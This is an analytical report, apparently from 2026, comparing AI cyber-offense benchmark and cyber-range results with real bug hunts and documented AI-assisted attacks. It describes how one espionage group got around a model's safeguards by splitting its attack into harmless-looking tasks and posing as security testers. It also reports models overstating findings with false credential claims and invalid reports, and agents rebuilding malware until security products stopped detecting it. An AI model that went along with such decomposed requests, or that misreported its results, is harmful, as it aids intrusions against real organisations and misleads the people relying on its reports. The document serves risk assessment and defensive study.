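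Astra also succeeded when there was no published flaw for it to remember. During the rebuilt test, it discovered two zero-days and used them in its attacks. On another OpenAI test of 22 challenges, 21 of which involved zero-days, Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

**Harder flaws.** OpenAI warns that some of the 20 recent flaws may not allow anyone to run their own code under the test's rules. If eight were impossible to exploit this way, for example, the highest possible score would be 60%, and Astra's 39% would be about two-thirds of that. Astra's perfect score on the original tasks shows that each of those can be completed, though not always through the intended flaw.

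The rebuilt test includes official Chrome releases for Linux as well as V8 by itself. The turn limit also affects scores. OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% score to the 300-turn limit, and the model reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

The scoring seems to have changed too. OpenAI describes the new results as rates of running the attacker's code and doesn't mention partial credit. The score is presumably an average over several attempts rather than the best of five, because 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, which isn't a whole number. If Astra had the same 39% chance on every attempt at every flaw, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92% of them (1 − 0.61^5). If it always succeeded on some flaws and never on others, taking the best of five would still give about 39%. The new scoring could therefore account for most of the fall or almost none of it.

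OpenAI could separate these explanations by testing Astra on the old flaws under the new rules, or by giving both sets of flaws to a model trained before either became public. If that model's score fell as far as Astra's, memorization would be an unlikely cause. Without such tests, nobody can attribute the whole 61-point fall to memorization or treat the 39% as a clean estimate of Astra's success rate against new Chrome flaws. The 39% is still better evidence about new flaws than the 100%, because Astra could not have studied the flaws behind the 39% in training.

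### The same flaws with and without protections

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly how much protections matter. It contains 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs such as the video software FFmpeg, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each one, the model receives an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into an exploit that retrieves a secret. An AI judge then checks that the model used the intended flaw.

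In the main runs, Wang and colleagues switched off standard protections such as unpredictable memory locations and V8's heap sandbox. Each model had one attempt at each task, with a two-hour limit. They then switched the protections on and retested each model on the tasks it had solved. The table shows how many tasks four of the seven models solved with the protections off and then on.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
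|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 |

Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes, GPT-5.5 about 18% and GPT-5.4 about 6%. Opus 4.6 and the three models not shown kept none. A tester therefore can't predict a model's score on protected targets by reducing its score on unprotected ones by a standard percentage, because the right percentage depends on the model. Some of the losses may also be due to chance, since a model that solves a task once might fail on a second attempt under the same conditions.

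Target size mattered less than Heelan's caveat might suggest. Mythos Preview exploited about 21% of the flaws in both ordinary programs and V8, while GPT-5.5 exploited 14% and 15%, respectively. However, the two sets of flaws may not be equally difficult, because some of the V8 flaws came from human reports, which Wang and colleagues found easier to exploit than crashes discovered by automated testing. The kernel was harder for both models, but GPT-5.5 did better there than Mythos Preview. A test on ordinary programs alone would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order for kernel attacks.

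OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3% on a revised version of the benchmark with 869 tasks. OpenAI removed the time limit but kept a token limit. It doesn't specify in its description which protections were on. If it used the benchmark's main setup, they were off, and the 42.4% would overstate Astra's success at exploiting the same flaws in normally protected software.

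### How far Heelan's prediction held

The closest test to the one Heelan asked for is Astra's attack on a hardened browser, which OpenAI reported in September. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Human experts supervised for safety but offered no ideas. Astra had web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies that work on parts of the task. After 29 hours, it had a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then realized that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours.

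This confirms Heelan's forecast that models would soon be able to exploit large browser engines, and goes beyond it, because Astra also found the flaws and defeated the outer defenses. It doesn't give a success rate, because OpenAI reports the hours and subagents used on one browser, not how many exploits a stated number of tokens produced across many targets. Other hardened targets withstood attack, including the seven hardest in Irregular's tests on real systems. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview scanned the Linux kernel several thousand times and found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but could not turn any of them into a working remote exploit. It did write nearly a dozen exploits that let someone already using a computer take full control of it.

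The results support only part of Heelan's claim that attackers can trade tokens for exploits, because extra computing time helped only the model that was already good enough to use it. In a six-hour version of ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes in the first half hour and then made almost no progress, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. Heelan had listed a capable model among his requirements, but success on QuickJS could not show how capable a model had to be to exploit Firefox or V8. The QuickJS experiment was therefore weak evidence about which model would succeed against a browser, though it was good evidence that exploit writing suits automated search.

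None of these tests covered the situations Heelan was less certain about. The models worked on copies of their targets, could try again after a mistake, and faced no defender. Lee and Brumley do not grade whether an exploit would work on a slightly different version of V8 or get past a company's security software. An attacker who guesses the version wrong may crash the victim's browser and get no second chance.

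## Does success in a simulated network predict success in a live one?

A working browser exploit gives an attacker control of one computer. An attacker who wants a company's research data usually must also find the machine that holds it, steal login details and move through the network, which can take days. Cyber ranges test this part of an attack. At the start of 2026, no AI model had completed any of AISI's ranges. By November, two models were completing the hardest range in every finished run. Researchers have much less evidence from live networks, and one of the most detailed studies, from December 2025, used older models.

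### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a whole company network, unlike a typical CTF challenge, and the model has to steal data from a protected database inside it. The task has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones, and would take a human about 20 hours. The model has to survey the network, exploit flaws, steal login details, take software apart to see how it works, and use one machine to reach the next. The steps depend on one another, unlike a set of separate puzzles, so a model that finds a password and loses track of it may get stuck ten steps later.

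AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Those figures imply that Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 30% success rate would have about a 96% chance of completing each step (0.963^32 ≈ 0.30), and its failed attempts would average about 12 steps. Mythos Preview's failed attempts got further than that, so the later steps are probably harder. A model that completes half the steps is therefore less than halfway to completing the attack.

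Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the part that resembles an ordinary office network, before it could show whether it can attack industrial equipment, so the failure was weak evidence about that ability.

AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which it says completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten and 26% to 88% for six. The improvement on The Last Ones could be due to chance, although the first completions of Cooling Tower also suggest that the newer version was better.

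Both ranges have weak defenses, and AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended networks.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its corporate, management and research systems are administered separately. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection software that watches individual machines for attacks (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI did not plant a route through the network, so there was no guarantee that one existed.

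The model starts on a Linux computer equipped for hacking, with a connection to the network but no login details for the company's systems. It has to recover the hash of the main administrator's password for the research systems. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often use it in place of the password. AISI gave the models this goal and no other guidance.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
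|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI took to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares building a test with passing it. A fair comparison would use the time human attackers needed to break in.

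How the models succeeded matters as much as the count. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. A model that only applies a known technique to a planted flaw will succeed elsewhere if the same flaw is there, but one that can investigate an unfamiliar system has a better chance against networks whose weaknesses nobody has described.

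Several conditions still made Zero Energy easier than a well-run company network. The endpoint protection was automatic, and no security team, human or AI, investigated or responded to alerts. AISI had to turn off a group of Windows protections because they worked badly inside a simulated network. One of these, Credential Guard, makes it harder to steal login secrets from a running computer. The machines' software also dated from before September 2026, so it lacked recent security updates when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

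A mistake in the setup gave the models another advantage. The range's router let them forge connections that appeared to come from inside the company, so they could reach protected internal services, including the servers that check logins, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI treats the runs as "assumed compromise", in which the attacker already has a foothold. In the next version of the range, AISI will test outside and inside starts separately, which should show how much of the success depended on this error.

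AISI also switched off OpenAI's safeguards, so the results measure the models' capability rather than what the public could get them to do.

Other conditions may have held the models back. They had no internet access, and AISI thinks that better supporting software, bigger budgets or human guidance could all improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of the models' hacking skill, but the 100% success rate is not a floor for attacks on real companies, because it could be much lower against a company with a security team.

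Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this range. Its true success rate there is probably at least 78% (at 95% confidence). But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so the model could have got in through the same unusual weakness every time. To estimate the share of companies the model could break into, AISI would need to test it on many different networks.

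### A live university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) ran its test on a network that people were using. A penetration test is an authorized attack that looks for weaknesses so that the owner can fix them. The network belonged to the computer science department of a large research university and had about 8,000 machines on 12 subnetworks. Seven subnetworks were open to the internet, and the other five required a private connection.

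Ten security professionals were each paid a flat $2,000 to take part. Each got a student-level account, a Linux computer equipped for hacking, and up to ten hours of active work. The AI agents used the same kind of computer. Lin and colleagues built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, for long tasks of this kind. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns work to other models running in parallel, and a separate component checks each finding before it is submitted. One version ran on GPT-5 and the other on a mixture of models. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

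The table gives the number of vulnerability reports and how many proved real, calculated from the percentages Lin and colleagues published.

| Participant | Reports | Valid | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals, combined | 71 | 69 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

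Each professional made between 3 and 13 valid reports. Some found the same flaws, so together they found 49 different ones. Three other agents found nothing, because two refused the task and one stalled while surveying the network.

About a third of the agents' reports were false, compared with 3% of the professionals'. In one case, the agent ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password. The website had returned a code that normally means success, but it had only sent the agent back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

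Lin and colleagues ranked the participants by a score that gives more points for severe and technically difficult findings. The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The ranking depends partly on the formula, which deducts nothing for false reports. ARTEMIS would have come third by number of valid findings, behind two professionals with 13 each.

The study also allows a rare direct comparison between a puzzle test and a live network. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a simpler agent, a difference of about one task. On the university network, it scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent, which stopped in just under two hours while ARTEMIS kept working. The Cybench scores alone gave little indication that the choice of agent would matter so much on the live network.

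Inside CyAgent, GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on Cybench (45.9% vs. 35%) but slightly lower on the live network (19.4 vs. 23.6 points). Each agent had only one run on the network, so this small reversal may be due to chance. The gap between ARTEMIS and CyAgent is less likely to be due to chance.

The study differed from a real attack in several ways. The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved actions that the defenses flagged and would normally have blocked. A researcher watched each agent and could stop it at any time. The rules banned phishing, locking people out of their accounts, and anything that might disrupt a service. Ten hours was also short compared with the one or two weeks that professional penetration tests usually last. Participants only had to find and demonstrate weaknesses, not reach a particular database, take anything from it, or remain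 in the network unnoticed.

AISI's April results for The Last Ones cover none of the models in this study, so the two sources can't be combined to show how well range scores predict live results. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are also much weaker than the models of late 2026. The study is more useful as evidence about which features of a live network hinder or help an AI agent.

### How each missing feature affects the prediction

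Success rates on a range without active defenders overestimate success against a monitored company. The size of the error depends partly on how long the attack takes. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting him out. An attack as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy would escape detection about 57% of the time (0.9^5.3). One as long as its median run would escape about 20% of the time, and one as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run only about 1%. Both models have perfect records on the undefended range, but the faster one would be far more likely to succeed against this hypothetical team.

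A real security team's chances of detecting the model would vary from hour to hour. The model may spend much of its time analyzing data on its own computer, where the victim can't see it. It might also deliberately slow down to attract less attention. But GPT-6 Astra's weak results on Irregular's evasion tasks suggest that hiding is harder for it than breaking in.

In 2026, Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells security services to the US government, ran a test with more of a defense. It asked 18 models to break into a live network built for the test and take control of its accounts. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes the network as defended. Booz Allen scored each model from traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors, so a model got credit only for what it had demonstrably done. Claude Mythos took full control on every attempt when it started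 with a stolen employee login. It was also the only model to succeed from outside without a login.

These results are evidence that a model can succeed on a network with detection equipment. They are weaker evidence that it can succeed against a security team, because recording an intrusion doesn't stop it. A test of the effect of defenders needs someone to act on the alerts during the attack, for example by disconnecting a machine or canceling a stolen password.

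The ranking also changed when Booz Allen added supporting software. It had first tested the models without any. With an attack harness, which organizes the work much as ARTEMIS does, a model ranked 15th matched the leader. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that tests of models in isolation understate the risk. The firm has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the university study supports it.

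Penalties for noisy actions are a separate issue from defenders. AISI's April ranges had no such penalties, so a model had no reason to look for a quieter method, and its success rate there overestimates how often it would succeed against a company where alerts have consequences. But a tester who assumed from the alerts in the logs that the model would always be that noisy would underestimate it, because a model told that it must stay hidden might scan fewer machines or use stolen logins instead of exploits. To find out how well a model adapts, testers have to tell it about the penalty and then apply it.

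A range is also easier than a live network because mistakes are less likely to end the attack. A model that crashes a service on a range may lose some time, but on a live network the crash might lead an engineer to investigate. Suppose a model could always complete The Last Ones given enough retries, but each of the 32 steps carried a 2% chance of a mistake that would end a real operation. It would complete a real attack of the same length about 52% of the time (0.98^32). The university study couldn't measure this risk, because its rules excluded disruptive actions and its staff let suspicious ones through.

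The size of a simulated network can make a test overstate or understate how well a model would do on a live one. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks, so it offers fewer ways in, but the model also has less to search. Suppose each machine has a one in a thousand chance of having a flaw that lets an attacker in. A network of 50 machines would have at least one such flaw about 5% of the time. A network of 8,000 would almost certainly have one, and probably several, but the attacker would have to find one among many more machines.

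Lin and colleagues chose four flaws that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints of varying detail. It found each flaw at least once, which suggests that it could exploit or confirm the flaws but had trouble recognizing where to look. A planted route in a small network makes searching easier because there are few other places to look, so success on The Last Ones probably overstates how well a model would search a large network. The direction of Zero Energy's bias is less clear, because without a planted route, its small size may have made the attack harder.

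Clutter, meaning old equipment, forgotten accounts and unusual software, can also either hinder or help an AI. Four-fifths of the professionals found a serious flaw in a device that gives remote control of Windows machines through a graphical web page. ARTEMIS worked through text commands and had trouble with the page, so it reported some minor faults in the device and moved on. ARTEMIS did better on an old server whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not open its web page. The professionals gave up, but both versions of ARTEMIS connected with a text command that skipped the security check, and broke in.

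A tidy range is easier to attack because it lacks the confusing devices that create false leads, but harder because it lacks forgotten machines. In a weakly defended range such as The Last Ones, the missing false leads probably matter more, because the designers have already supplied a weakness. In a hardened range, leaving out neglected machines may remove the easiest ways in. Zero Energy also has no cloud services, which most organizations now use to manage logins, so results from it don't show whether a model would find a cloud system easier or harder to attack.

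### What range success supports

The completions of The Last Ones support AISI's April conclusion that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network after somebody has given it access. That matters outside the laboratory only if such networks exist, and the university study suggests that serious weaknesses are common enough for it to matter. Within ten hours, all ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a system, even though the university scanned for vulnerabilities every month and had strict rules about installing updates.

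Zero Energy supports the stronger conclusion that a model can find its own way through a small network that follows much of the standard security advice, if the model starts with some access and nobody responds to the attack. This rules out one reassuring explanation of the earlier results, that models could only follow routes a designer had prepared for them.

AISI goes further and says the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. AISI relies on this second criterion. The runs fit much of it, since the models received a goal and invented their own methods. It is more doubtful that the attacks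 were end-to-end, because the faulty router let the models skip the initial break-in and the exercise ended when they had the password hash.

"Hardened" can also mean different things. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run but none of Irregular's Elite challenges. These results can both be true because Irregular tested individual products. In a network, an attacker can also exploit the way machines trust one another, without defeating the best-protected product. Zero Energy also lacked some standard Windows protections. A company can't infer from either result alone how well its own network would resist an attack.

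We also can't infer from a model's success on a range how often it would succeed against a company with an alert security team. But many companies don't have people watching at all hours. If nobody looks at the alerts from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday, an intruder has 62 hours, which is longer than the median run of either Astra model on Zero Energy.

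## How do test scores compare with real attacks and bug hunts?

Security teams that respond to intruders are hard to simulate, but criminals and spies have been using AI models against real organizations since at least 2025. Developers have published accounts of some of these attacks. AI systems have also searched widely used software for unknown flaws. In one competition, the same systems faced planted and real flaws at the same time, which allows a cleaner comparison than the attacks do.

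### Scores and outcomes side by side

The table below lists each model's score on Cybench, the collection of contest puzzles, along with its best range result and its first published outcome outside a test environment. Most of the 2025 scores come from TakeoverBench, a website that tracks benchmark results. GPT-5's scores come from Lin and colleagues' study of a university network, and the scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and later models come from *Section 3*. Anthropic reported the range result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI reported the others. Blank cells indicate missing data.

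| Model | Released | Cybench score | Best range result | First documented field outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 35% | | 4 valid reports out of 7 on the university network (December 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 38% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 38% | | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 46–49% | | 4 to 6 valid reports on the university network, depending on the agent (December 2025) |
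| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 55% | Success in 2 of 5 attempts on one range, no real progress on 5 of 9 ranges | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 89% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100% | 16 of 32 steps of The Last Ones, on average | 22 flaws found in Firefox (March 2026) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% | The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (newer version) | New flaws found in the Linux kernel (April 2026) |
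| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | | Zero Energy in 11 of 11 completed runs | Attack on a hardened browser through flaws it had discovered (September 2026) |

The Cybench scores are only roughly comparable because testers left out different tasks and allowed different numbers of attempts. With ten attempts per task, Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.5%, according to Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025).

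Scores and outcomes both improved over these 16 months, but nobody could calculate a meaningful correlation from the table. The field outcomes have no common scale, and they depend on who looked for them. For example, Opus 4.6 has a Firefox entry because Anthropic was already working with Mozilla. No row contains a criminal attack, because Anthropic has described such attacks without specifying which version of a model the attackers used.

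### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins.

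The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A person entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told the model that they worked for real security companies and were testing defenses. The model surveyed networks, found and exploited flaws, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. People decided when to move from surveying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take.

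Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. But the estimate doesn't measure how much of the required skill came from the model. The attackers made the decisions most likely to expose the operation in those few minutes, and someone had to build the framework first.

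The model often overstated its findings. It sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. A CTF score doesn't reflect the time people spend checking false claims in a real attack, because in a CTF challenge a computer rejects a false flag at once and the model can try again.

### What the test scores would have predicted

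Anthropic's investigation lasted about ten days, so it ended before the company released Sonnet 4.5 on September 29. The attackers probably used Sonnet 4, Opus 4 or Opus 4.1, which all scored between 35% and 38% on Cybench. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that Opus 4 solved 65% of a separate set of 48 challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 52%. Opus 4 did especially well at attacking websites (80%). Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (July 2025) adds that Opus 4 was better than earlier models at multi-step attacks but struggled to follow a long plan when it met unexpected obstacles.

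Someone who knew these results in August 2025 could have predicted that a model would be useful for individual steps, particularly against websites, but would need help to carry out a long attack. GTG-1002 fits that prediction fairly well. The framework kept track of the attack and moved it from one phase to the next, and Anthropic's example involved a common type of web flaw.

The tests were worse at predicting how much the model could do without a person. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes test ranges of 25 to 50 machines. On five of these ranges, no model captured any important data. Anthropic called this evidence of a "critical gap" in the ability to carry out mostly autonomous attacks from start to finish. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat the earlier models on almost every measure, yet one of those earlier models had apparently just done most of the tactical work in a campaign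 that broke into several organizations.

Different tools explain part of this mismatch. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed the ranges along with a toolkit for attacking them. Anthropic stopped using the toolkit because models had improved, and gave Sonnet 4.5 only a command line on a computer equipped for hacking. The model then made no meaningful progress on the five hardest ranges. GTG-1002, however, had built its own toolkit. Testing without one helped Anthropic measure the model alone more accurately, but made the results less useful for predicting what a well-funded group could do with it.

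The attackers could also choose among targets. If the handful of break-ins was four, the success rate was about 13%. A group with that chance against each of 30 independent targets would break into at least one about 98% of the time (1 − 0.87^30). So a model that fails on most ranges can still help a spy who has many acceptable targets.

In late 2025, Irregular blamed the lack of large, fully automated attacks on models' trouble with long plans, keeping track of a network and recovering from errors. GTG-1002's framework and human operators made up for some of these weaknesses.

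### Attacks in 2026

Anthropic also published detailed accounts of attacks in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO attributes its account to Anthropic, so it doesn't independently confirm the findings.

Several attacks came from suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it. Most of their break-ins began with stolen login details. In one case, the attackers used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. These cases make AISI's practice of starting a model inside the network look realistic.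 But Zero Energy has no cloud services, so success there is only indirect evidence about attacks like these.

A second group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organizations, many connected with Ukraine. It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it.

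The Russian group's success doesn't necessarily contradict GPT-6 Astra's weak scores on Irregular's evasion tasks, because evasion can mean different things. Attackers can test malware in private as often as they like and quickly find out whether a product detects it. Heelan expected models to solve this kind of problem through repeated search. An intruder who has to stay hidden inside a live network can't practice this way, so the group's success doesn't show that the model was good at staying hidden there.

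A Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organizations. It stole student data from an education company, entered a retailer's production systems and took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also ran AI agents that searched security products and network equipment for flaws. One search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group confirmed several new flaws on its own copies of a security product. Testing on its own copies resembles the exploit benchmarks, in which a model works on a copy of its target and can fail without alerting defenders.

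A French-speaking activist working alone used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites. The exploit worked on at least four sites. The activist also took about 140,000 records, some containing people's political opinions, from a platform that political campaigns use.

In all these cases, the attackers used models from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Claude Fable or Claude Mythos, its most capable models. A researcher who correlated test scores with known attacks would therefore find the fewest attacks among the models with the highest scores. This is probably because access to those models is restricted and their safeguards are stronger, not because they lack the ability.

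Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable and new, not because they were typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used AI to develop malware. Only 6.5% had used it to move between machines inside a network, which is much of what a range tests. For most of these users, a test of malware writing would have been more relevant than a range.

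Guru and colleagues rated the accounts that did use AI inside networks as the most dangerous. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, but it differed from them in how it chained the techniques together.

### Planted flaws and real ones

Bug hunts are easier to compare with test scores than attacks are, because people can check each flaw without first having to catch a criminal. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that used language models and other tools to find and repair flaws without human help, and the systems ran for about 143 hours. The organizers had planted 63 flaws, most inspired by past ones, in real open-source software. Because the software was real, the systems could also find flaws that nobody had planted.

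DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results announced with the winners. In *SoK* (2026), Zhang, Park and colleagues analyzed the competition's full database and counted more real flaws than DARPA had announced.

| | Planted flaws | Real flaws (DARPA) | Real flaws (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the software | 63 | unknown | unknown |
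| Found by at least one team | 54 (86%) | 18 | 25 |
| Repaired | 43 | 11 | 12 |
| Repaired, as a share of those found | 80% | 61% | 48% |

In the final, systems that were good at finding planted flaws could also find real ones. All seven teams found at least one real flaw, including a team that scored only 9.6 points to the winner's 392.8. At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 22 planted flaws and one real one (DARPA, 2024). Both numbers were higher in the final, but it was also a larger event with bigger budgets.

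The 86% can't be compared with a success rate on real flaws, because nobody knows how many real flaws the software contained. If it had 30, the teams found most of them, but if it had 3,000, they found fewer than 1%. DARPA also had to correct the number of planted flaws it had announced, from 70 to 63, which raised the share found from 77% to 86%.

Many of the planted flaws were also easy to find. Zhang and colleagues ran a fuzzer, a standard tool that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it malfunction, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws without any AI. Together, the teams found 22 of the other 29, or 76%, which better indicates what the language models added.

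The planted flaws were also more often in the programming language C than the real ones were. Of the planted flaws, 40 were in C and 23 in Java, while only six of DARPA's 18 real flaws were in C. One possible reason is that the organizers chose software that works with OSS-Fuzz, a service that runs fuzzers on open-source projects, so earlier fuzzing may have already removed many of the real C flaws. The fuzzer found 75% of the planted C flaws but only 17% of the Java ones, so the real flaws that remained would then have been harder to find or in Java. Planting flaws reintroduces easy ones of the kind that years of testing had removed, so a high score on planted flaws may overstate how well a system would do on well-tested software.

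The lower repair rate for real flaws is another reason for caution, although the gap is much smaller in DARPA's count than in the later one. The organizers checked repairs with automatic tests, and a wrong repair can pass those tests. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI agents the planted flaws and inputs that triggered them, then had people review every repair that passed the tests. The reviewers rejected 20 of one agent's 53 repairs and 26 of the other's 57. Some of the rejected repairs stopped the crash without correcting the underlying error, and others changed what the program did.

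The teams' scores also partly measured reliability. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through the final, while the winner kept collecting points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that only applied basic techniques, but did so reliably, would have placed in the top three. Reliability matters in real use too, but a crash in August 2025 is weak evidence of what the same system could do after its makers fixed it.

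### Bug hunts on real software

DARPA then offered the finalists prize money for finding and fixing flaws in important software outside the competition. By March 2026, they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database program SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. To do this, the teams had to change their systems, because the competition had used tightly structured inputs and a scoring program, whereas software maintainers send all kinds of code and need reports that a person can read. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, built an entirely new system for medical devices because it had to analyze them without their source code.

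The 83 flaws show that the ability carried over, but only after more engineering. The unmodified systems would have found fewer, and that number would have depended on how well they fit the new task as well as how good they were at finding flaws.

Companies have reported similar results. According to Irregular, an AI agent from the security company XBOW reached first place on the leaderboard of HackerOne, where companies pay outsiders to report flaws, though XBOW reported this itself. The 22 Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 found are stronger evidence about a single model, because Mozilla worked on them with Anthropic.

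None of these counts gives the share of reports that were valid. To calculate it, a researcher needs the total number of reports the maintainers received, including those they rejected. A model that sends 25 reports and finds 22 flaws is a great help to a small project, but if it sends 2,000 reports to find the same 22, the maintainers may be worse off because they have to read the other 1,978.

Two results suggest how large the difference can be. On the university network, about a third of the AI agents' reports were false. Sonnet 4.5 caused 197 crashes that might have pointed to security problems while working through CyberGym, a benchmark based on past flaws in open-source software. Anthropic estimated that a person would need 1.5 to 10 days to sort through them. The model built its own sorting method in about three hours and picked out six good candidates (3% of the crashes). Even those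 six still needed investigation, so it would be wrong to report all 197 crashes as flaws found.

CyberGym also compares reproducing a known flaw with finding a different one. The model gets a description of a past flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. If the input also crashes the repaired version of the program, the model has hit a different flaw. Anthropic reports that with 30 attempts per task, Sonnet 4.5 reproduced the described flaw in 66.7% of programs and found a different one in over 33%. Thirty attempts at a task cost about $45.

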